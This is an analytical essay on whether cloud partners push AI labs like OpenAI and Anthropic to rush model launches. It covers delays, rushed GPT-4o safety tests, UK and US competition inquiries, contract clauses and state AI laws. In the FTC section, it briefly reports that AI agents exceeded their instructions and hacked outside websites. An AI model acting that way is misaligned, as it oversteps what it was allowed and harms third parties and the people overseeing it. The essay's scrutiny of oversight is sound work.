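In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to train models only if it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026). In June the company wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and outsiders could verify it, Gizmodo reported.

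Anthropic took a similar position in its October prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it. Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also reads the prospectus as a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. If so, competition gives the company a strong reason to keep going even without a demand from Amazon or Google.

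In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company facing such risks could argue for delaying a release on financial as well as moral grounds.

Anthropic then slowed down slightly on its own. On 30 November, Amodei revealed that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, it mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely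 more than a few months apart.

He also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. The wait does not by itself postpone sales, so partners would have less reason to object to it than to a late launch.

The six-week delay is some of the best evidence that a lab with huge cloud bills can still wait. But Amodei is the only source for it, and nobody outside Anthropic has seen the original schedule. Anthropic could also use the chips for other work during the delay, and it had plenty of cash after its stock market offering, which a smaller lab waiting for its next investment would not have.

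Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead to follow its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it does not, and that sometimes it has little choice. It is hard to tell which of these describes the Mythos release while the number of available chips remains secret.

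### Two launches with no visible request from Microsoft

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without telling at least two of its directors. Microsoft had a few weeks' notice, and some of its employees worried that the chatbot would overshadow the new Bing. If Microsoft wanted to protect Bing, it had more reason to ask for a delay than for an early launch. The free chatbot also contributed nothing at first to OpenAI's $100 million revenue target.

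Microsoft may still have had an indirect influence. OpenAI was negotiating for $10 billion from Microsoft and would have benefited from showing that the public wanted its technology. But it was not prepared for the demand. GeekWire reports that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. If OpenAI had planned the launch mainly to impress Microsoft, it would probably have prepared for more users or told its directors beforehand.

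Helen Toner testified that the lack of notice did not surprise her because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She thought it showed that OpenAI had inadequate processes for decisions that mattered to its mission. OpenAI's managers could launch a product without consulting the directors, so they did not need pressure from a partner to move quickly.

GPT-4o, which handles speech and images as well as text, is a clearer case of haste. OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May 2024, and some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. Three people familiar with the matter described this to The Washington Post, whose article the Sun Journal republished. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

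The tests of GPT-4o were supposed to find out whether it could help cause a catastrophe, for example by teaching someone to build a biological weapon. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new procedure for such risks. The testers compressed the work into a single week, and OpenAI warned the advisers reviewing the results that they would have little time.

OpenAI had taken some precautions. Its testers held practice runs in the weeks before the launch and had human evaluators ready in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April the testers agreed with Mira Murati and other leaders on a fallback plan to launch an earlier, already tested version if they found anything alarming. A member of the testing team said a week had been enough to complete the tests but admitted the timing had been "squeezed". A company spokesperson denied OpenAI had cut corners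 and said it had held back some audio and visual features for further safety work.

The employees had expected the model to pass, so the short schedule may not have changed the result, but it left less time to investigate anything unexpected. William Saunders, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI that February, described a wider pattern of rushing safety work to meet launch dates.

None of these people blamed Microsoft. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests it wanted to get ahead of a rival. Microsoft's own developer conference began eight days later, and OpenAI may have wanted the model ready for that too. Emails from when OpenAI's leaders chose the date could show which event mattered to them.

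### Telling the reasons apart

Anthropic faced several kinds of pressure at once in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and by one measure it soon accounted for 13% of business spending on AI, compared with 8% for Claude Fable. Anthropic was considering releasing a new model in response, before its planned stock market listing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). A week before that report, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

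Three sources connected the possible launch to competition with OpenAI. Some investors were reconsidering whether Anthropic still led the market, so the listing made the competition more urgent. Anthropic was weighing the cost of new models against its profits and checking the safety of its next model. The sources did not mention a request from Amazon or Google.

Four explanations compete with pressure from a partner, and a lab's internal records could help to separate them.

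| Reason for a fast launch | Evidence that would point to it |
| --- | --- |
| Competition between labs | The lab moves the date after a rival's announcement and before it hears from a partner |
| Leaders' own aims | Leaders choose the date before the partner knows about the product, or keep it when the partner objects |
| Demand from customers | The date follows customers' complaints or cancellations, and the lab also hurries on services that earn the partner nothing |
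| A stock market listing | The launch date moves when the listing date moves |
| Pressure from a partner | The lab changes an existing plan soon after a request, a threat or an offer from the partner |

Of the other reasons labs move fast, competition has the most evidence, partly because companies talk about it openly. Microsoft is a useful comparison because it has its own cloud and still hurried with Bing to challenge Google. According to The State of AI, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2026 said the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

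Leaders may want to move fast even when their company is ahead. Amodei argues that Anthropic can push rivals to adopt safer practices more effectively if it leads, and he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. CA23 (2026) goes further in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, inferring that the company intends to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead for safety research. This is a critic's interpretation of Anthropic's behaviour, but a company with that strategy would hurry even if it owned all its data centres.

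The effect of a stock market listing is harder to isolate. Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after it filed confidentially for its offering. A successful product would have helped to attract investors, but a harmful launch could have ruined the offering. Penn said the safeguards were the reason for the date. OpenAI also filed confidentially in June. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying concerns about AI safety made it a bad time. If a planned listing had been speeding up OpenAI's releases, they should have slowed somewhat after that, unless competition kept them fast.

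These reasons can also strengthen a partner's influence. A lab that is losing customers to a rival must still meet its minimum spending commitments, which makes a delay harder to bear. In such a case, it is more useful to ask whether the lab would have launched later if it had faced the same rival but owed less than to ask whether competition or dependence caused the launch.

### Why a partner may want a delay

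Partners do not always benefit from speed. If a company sells a lab's model to its own customers and the model helps criminals or gives dangerous advice, customers may blame or sue both the company and the lab. Microsoft, for example, had to restrict Bing's chatbot within days of launching it.

A partner may also sell a competing model. The Information reported in 2023 that Microsoft and OpenAI were at times offering nearly identical products to the same customers. Amazon is in a similar position with Anthropic. The analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that Amazon would often see Anthropic as "the enemy", and another analyst thought that Amazon would not suffer much if the leading lab stumbled. But Roytburg also reports that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter. Amazon would therefore have risked a great deal by damaging Anthropic to help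 its own models.

A shortage of chips gives partners another reason to prefer a later launch. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* explains that a hyperscaler has to consider what else it could do with each chip. Microsoft could have reported faster Azure growth by renting out more capacity, but it prioritized its own software because that earns higher margins. Amazon has to divide its capacity among its retail business, its cloud customers and two competing labs.

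Suppose a partner can earn $1.5 million a day by using a group of chips for its own software, or $1 million a day by renting them to a lab. If the lab needs those chips to launch a new model, the partner earns an extra $15 million for every 30 days the launch is delayed. It could gain this without asking for a delay, by giving the lab only the capacity their contract requires.

Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue may also give it little reason to hurry. GeekWire, citing The Information, reports that the April 2026 agreement caps total payments at $38 billion. If OpenAI paid 20% of nearly $50 billion in annual revenue, Microsoft would receive almost $10 billion a year and come close to the cap by 2030, even if revenue didn't grow. If revenue keeps growing, payments will probably reach the cap sooner, and a late launch would then delay Microsoft's income but not reduce it.

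A delay that a partner wanted for commercial reasons can look like a safety delay to outsiders. The lab may truthfully say that it used the extra time for testing, even if the delay happened because the partner failed to provide enough chips. A researcher who looks only for rushed launches would miss this kind of influence.

### Microsoft's fear of becoming IBM

In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest up to $10 billion more in OpenAI, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981 with an operating system from Microsoft, then a small supplier. Microsoft kept the right to sell the software to other manufacturers and eventually gained far more power over the industry than IBM.

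Nadella testified at the Musk trial that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. He called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it took scarce computing power away from its own AI teams. If OpenAI had then delayed its models or given them to a competitor, Microsoft would have had fewer of its own to use instead.

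The email shows that Nadella was privately worried about needing OpenAI too much in the same year that Altman told employees Microsoft's investment depended on reaching the $100 million target. If Altman had asked for more time, he would have had a better chance of getting it than his employees probably realised. But OpenAI still needed the money, and a partner that fears dependence may press harder for early access to the technology.

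Nadella testified that he wanted Microsoft to have rights to the technology the partnership produced and to keep developing its own skills. When Altman consulted him about OpenAI's new board in November 2023, Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's rivals. He stressed that the board could have ignored his advice. One person he suggested, the former Gates Foundation chief executive Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board later, so Microsoft's recommendations had more effect than was apparent from the first appointments.

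## Competition inquiries and ways to protect a release decision

On 8 December 2023, 17 days after OpenAI announced Altman's return, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began asking whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. After 15 months, it decided that Microsoft had a great deal of influence over OpenAI but did not control it, so the CMA had no power to intervene.

Competition authorities can demand private documents from both a lab and its partner, so their findings are some of the best evidence about these relationships. But the authorities look for harm to competition, and a partner can make a lab rush its safety tests without harming competition.

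### What the UK authority looks for

If a partner persuades a lab to launch a model two months early, customers get another product sooner and rivals may have to cut their prices. A competition authority would normally welcome both. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) mentions that one benefit of such partnerships is that labs can "bring their models to market faster". The authority would worry much more about a partner that held back a lab's model to protect its own product, even if the lab used the extra time for safety tests.

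UK merger law recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest in another company. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine the other company's policy without a controlling interest. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect that policy but not determine it. "Policy" means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy, so it would presumably cover the timing of a major launch.

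Material influence can come from votes, board seats, loans or supply contracts. A cloud provider may have it if a lab depends so heavily on its computing power that the provider can affect the lab's commercial decisions. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) gives the example of a lender that could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the borrower follows a certain policy. Officials may also consider whether a company avoids some strategies because it expects an investor to object, which would cover a lab that moves a launch date for that reason without being asked.

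Besides influence, a review at the time required either that the lab have UK sales of more than £70 million or that the two companies together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. For a completed deal, the CMA had four months to act after the deal or after it learned the important facts, whichever came later.

| Partnership | Decision | Did the partner have material influence? | Why the CMA could not go further |
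| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | No conclusion | UK sales and market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No | Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | Influence had not become control |

### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA had missed its chance to review Microsoft's original influence. It did not investigate the 2019 investment because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about the new agreement in February 2023, but officials thought Microsoft's position had not changed. By the end of that year, the CMA could act only if Microsoft had moved from material influence to control.

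Microsoft admitted to material influence over OpenAI, and it had a reason to do so. If it had been influential since 2019, the CMA was too late to review that influence. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had any. It told officials that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. In September 2024 it changed its account. It described Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its power. OpenAI was seeking looser terms at the time, so it had an interest in making Microsoft look powerful.

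The CMA also relied on the companies' internal documents. It found that Microsoft could use its control of computing power to put "significant pressure" on OpenAI, and that one of Microsoft's actions had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. The published decision omits what Microsoft did, at the companies' request. Microsoft may have refused to let OpenAI use another cloud. The CMA does not mention a launch date, but this is strong evidence that a partner's control of computing power affected how a lab could sell its products.

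Microsoft's influence had limits. In August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which competed for Microsoft's business customers. OpenAI also made a deal with Apple, and Microsoft seems to have accepted it. But a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with Microsoft's did not go ahead after OpenAI discussed it with Microsoft.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy, partly because OpenAI had gained more freedom to use other clouds in January 2025. According to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) page, the CMA formally opened the inquiry on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day, after more than a year of preliminary work. It stressed that it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns.

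### Google, Amazon and Anthropic

Google had the right to advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA thought this right could contribute to influence, but other investors had similar rights and might give different advice. Anthropic also relied on several companies for computing power, funding and sales of its models. Google's agreements with Anthropic gave it no right of consent strong enough to amount to material influence.

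Officials read many internal documents from Google and Anthropic. The two companies were often in contact, mostly about technical matters, and officials found no sign that Google was trying to influence Anthropic's commercial policy. This is much better evidence than the absence of leaked messages from Google, but the evidence ends in 2024, before the companies' much larger deals of 2026.

Amazon had similar rights to advise Anthropic and could also raise concerns about its business. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Anthropic had committed long term to offering future models on Bedrock. The published text gives no deadline for each model, so this commitment does not establish that Amazon had a right to same-day access. Because Anthropic was too small in the UK, the CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence.

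Anthropic would probably pass the sales test now, even though the threshold has risen to £100 million. Even if only 1% of its revenue came from the UK, it would have earned about $163 million there in the first half of 2026. But the CMA would need a recent deal that gave Amazon or Google new influence, and buying more non-voting shares might not be enough.

### The FTC's warnings and later investigations

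FTC staff ended their January 2025 study with three areas to watch. They thought the partnerships could limit other developers' access to chips and engineers, make it harder for labs to change clouds, and give hyperscalers sensitive information that their competitors lack. The difficulty of changing clouds matters most for releases. The staff considered the partnerships' effect on competition to be outside the study's scope.

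Two commissioners objected even to these cautious warnings. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publishing the study but called this section speculation. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He also wanted the FTC to prevent large technology companies from controlling AI developers to protect themselves from competition.

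Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed with him and suggested that future work could examine whether contracts between these companies restrict free speech in consumer products. An authority could also examine whether such contracts affect safety, since they could influence how well a lab tests a product. Neither commissioner objected to the section on contract terms, which contains the finding on parity clauses.

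In a blog post about the study, FTC staff listed questions for future work, none of which concerned safety testing. The questions included whether other contract terms were possible and how hyperscalers share information between their investment and cloud teams.

Ferguson soon became the FTC's chairman and took over an existing antitrust investigation of Microsoft, Fortune (2025) reported. The agency expanded the investigation in early 2026, sending demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) describes questions about software licences and other business practices, but none about OpenAI's releases.

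Another FTC investigation deals more directly with safety. *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed in September 2026 that it was examining the dangers that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies might pose to consumers. Several companies had recently disclosed that their AI agents had exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites. In October, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Those documents might show a partner's role in a rushed launch, but the FTC is not known to have asked about such a role.

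No public action by either authority has changed the terms of these partnerships.

### Protections that contracts could provide

Labs and partners could protect release decisions in their own contracts without waiting for a regulator. Judging by the published terms, most of the possible protections have not yet been adopted.

| Protection | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A later funding deadline after a safety delay | Idea only; no public example |
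| An exception to parity for restricted releases | Done in practice for Mythos; no public clause |
| A ban on a partner releasing a model before the lab approves it | No public clause; Microsoft's licence has some safety guardrails |
| Publication of contract terms that affect releases | Partial, with many redactions |
| Outside evaluators who can report pressure | Evaluators work inside both labs; no public duty to report pressure from partners |

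### A 90-day delay with and without an extension

OpenAI postponed the launch of its newest model in late September 2026 over safety concerns, according to the Associated Press. A funding contract could allow for such a delay by giving the lab more time to meet its revenue target.

In the earlier example of a staged investment, an investor pays a lab $6 billion if its revenue reaches $20 billion in 2027. Suppose the lab's existing models earn $50 million a day and a new model, planned for 1 July, will add $12 million a day. If the model launches on time, the lab will earn $20.46 billion that year and receive the payment. But in June its testers find a serious fault, and fixing it delays the launch by 90 days, to 29 September. The lab then earns $19.38 billion and misses the target by about $620 million.

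An extension clause could delay the 12 months over which the investor counts revenue, so that they run from 1 April 2027 to 30 March 2028. That period would include 184 days of sales from the new model, as in the original plan. The lab would still earn $20.46 billion and would receive its $6 billion 90 days late.

The table assumes that other investors could replace only half the value of the payment if the lab lost it. It also assumes that the lab could borrow $6 billion for 90 days at 9% a year while it waited. All the figures are illustrative.

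| | Delay without an extension | Delay with an extension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue counted | $19.38 billion | $20.46 billion |
| Lost sales | $1.08 billion | $1.08 billion |
| Funding cost | $3.00 billion | $0.13 billion |
| Total cost of the delay | $4.08 billion | $1.21 billion |

The clause removes most of the cost in this example but does nothing about lost sales or cloud bills.

If the clause were worded to add 90 days to 2027, the investor would count 455 days of the lab's revenue, about $25 billion, which is far above the target.

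### Could a lab misuse the extension?

A lab with poor sales could claim a safety problem to get more time. Moving the 12-month period gives the lab no advantage if its sales are flat. If the existing models earned $48 million a day, for instance, the lab would earn $19.73 billion in either period and miss the target. But if those sales grew to average $49 million a day in the later period, the lab would earn $20.09 billion and get the money.

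The contract could make this harder by requiring an outside evaluator to confirm the fault and by limiting extensions to, say, 90 days for each payment. It could also raise the target slightly to allow for expected growth. But evidence of danger is often uncertain, so if the lab had to prove that a model was dangerous before it could get more time, it might launch a model that it had concerns about but couldn't prove was dangerous.

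Investors would also charge for the extra risk. Suppose an investor expects a 10% chance that the lab will use the clause, and that in a third of those cases the investor will have to pay $6 billion for shares worth 20% less. The investor's expected loss is $40 million. The lab has a 10% chance of saving about $2.9 billion, an expected saving of $290 million, so both sides would gain if the lab paid $100 million for the clause.

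But if other investors could replace 95% of the payment's value, the clause would be worth at most $30 million to the lab, which is less than the investor would charge for it. A rich lab therefore has little reason to buy this protection, while a lab that badly needs the money has much more reason to want it but may not be able to persuade the investor to agree.

### Restricted releases and early launches by a partner

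A parity clause could take effect only when a model becomes generally available. Until then, the partner could offer the model only to customers the lab had approved. Amazon, Google and Microsoft accepted a similar arrangement for Mythos, so this is workable. Writing the exception into the contract would protect the lab if a partner were less cooperative next time.

Partners might object that a lab could call almost any release restricted and sell to its best customers first. The contract could limit the exception to, for example, 100 customers and three months, and allow longer restrictions if an outside evaluator agreed that the risk remained. It could also require the lab to apply the same safety criteria to its own customers and the partner's.

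A separate clause could bar a partner from putting an unreleased model into its own product, as Microsoft did with GPT-4 in India. To be effective, the clause would have to let the lab cut off a partner that violated it.

A partner that had paid for early access would fear that the lab might withhold approval to protect its own products. The companies could reduce this risk by letting an independent reviewer apply the same test to both companies' releases. But a reviewer that depended on either company for future work might be reluctant to refuse approval, and a partner with broad rights to the technology would probably want something in return for giving up its freedom to launch.

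### Publishing the terms

Anthropic has already made some terms public in the redacted contracts it filed under stock market rules, but OpenAI has not yet had to publish its own.

Even regulators can miss important agreements. In October 2022, Google and Anthropic signed the first version of a side letter containing Google's consultation rights. The CMA learned of those rights only in April 2024, while examining Amazon's partnership with Anthropic.

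A disclosure rule could require labs to publish any term that gives a partner advance notice of a launch, early access to a model or a right to delay it. Companies could still keep prices and technical details confidential. They would probably object that competing clouds would demand the same terms. If every partner then asked for early access, the lab could be worse off, so labs might have to disclose some terms only to regulators.

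### Do the state laws cover partner contracts?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate how large developers manage serious AI risks. None appears to require a lab to publish its contracts with partners or report a partner's request to change a launch date, though the laws could still affect a partnership indirectly.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish certain information about a new frontier model before or when they deploy it. The law defines deployment broadly enough that giving a partner a model to use in its products would probably count, even if the lab had not yet released the model. If so, a launch like Bing chat would now require OpenAI to publish this information before releasing the model itself.

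The California law also bars developers from agreeing to contract terms that stop employees responsible for managing serious risks from reporting certain dangers to the authorities. A confidentiality clause with Amazon, for example, could not lawfully prevent a safety researcher at Anthropic from making such a report. The protection would help only if the researcher knew about the partner's request and had reason to believe it created a danger serious enough for the law to cover.

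New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone is unlikely to outweigh a partner's demand.

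The Illinois law could reveal more because it requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might notice if a lab completed only four of the eight weeks of tests its framework promised, but would not necessarily find out whether a partner, a rival or the lab's own managers had caused the shortfall.

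### Evaluators inside the labs

An outside evaluator working inside a lab has a better chance of seeing why a schedule changed. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. It says in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that the organisations can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

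Neither arrangement is known to require evaluators to look for pressure from partners. To do so, they would need the original launch plan, records of later changes and relevant messages from the partner. They would also need permission to report a commercial request, because a lab could otherwise redact it as confidential while publishing all the safety results.

Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the FTC is investigating METR, an evaluator, as well as the two labs. The investigation could expose weaknesses in METR's work, but it could also make evaluators more careful about what they put in writing.
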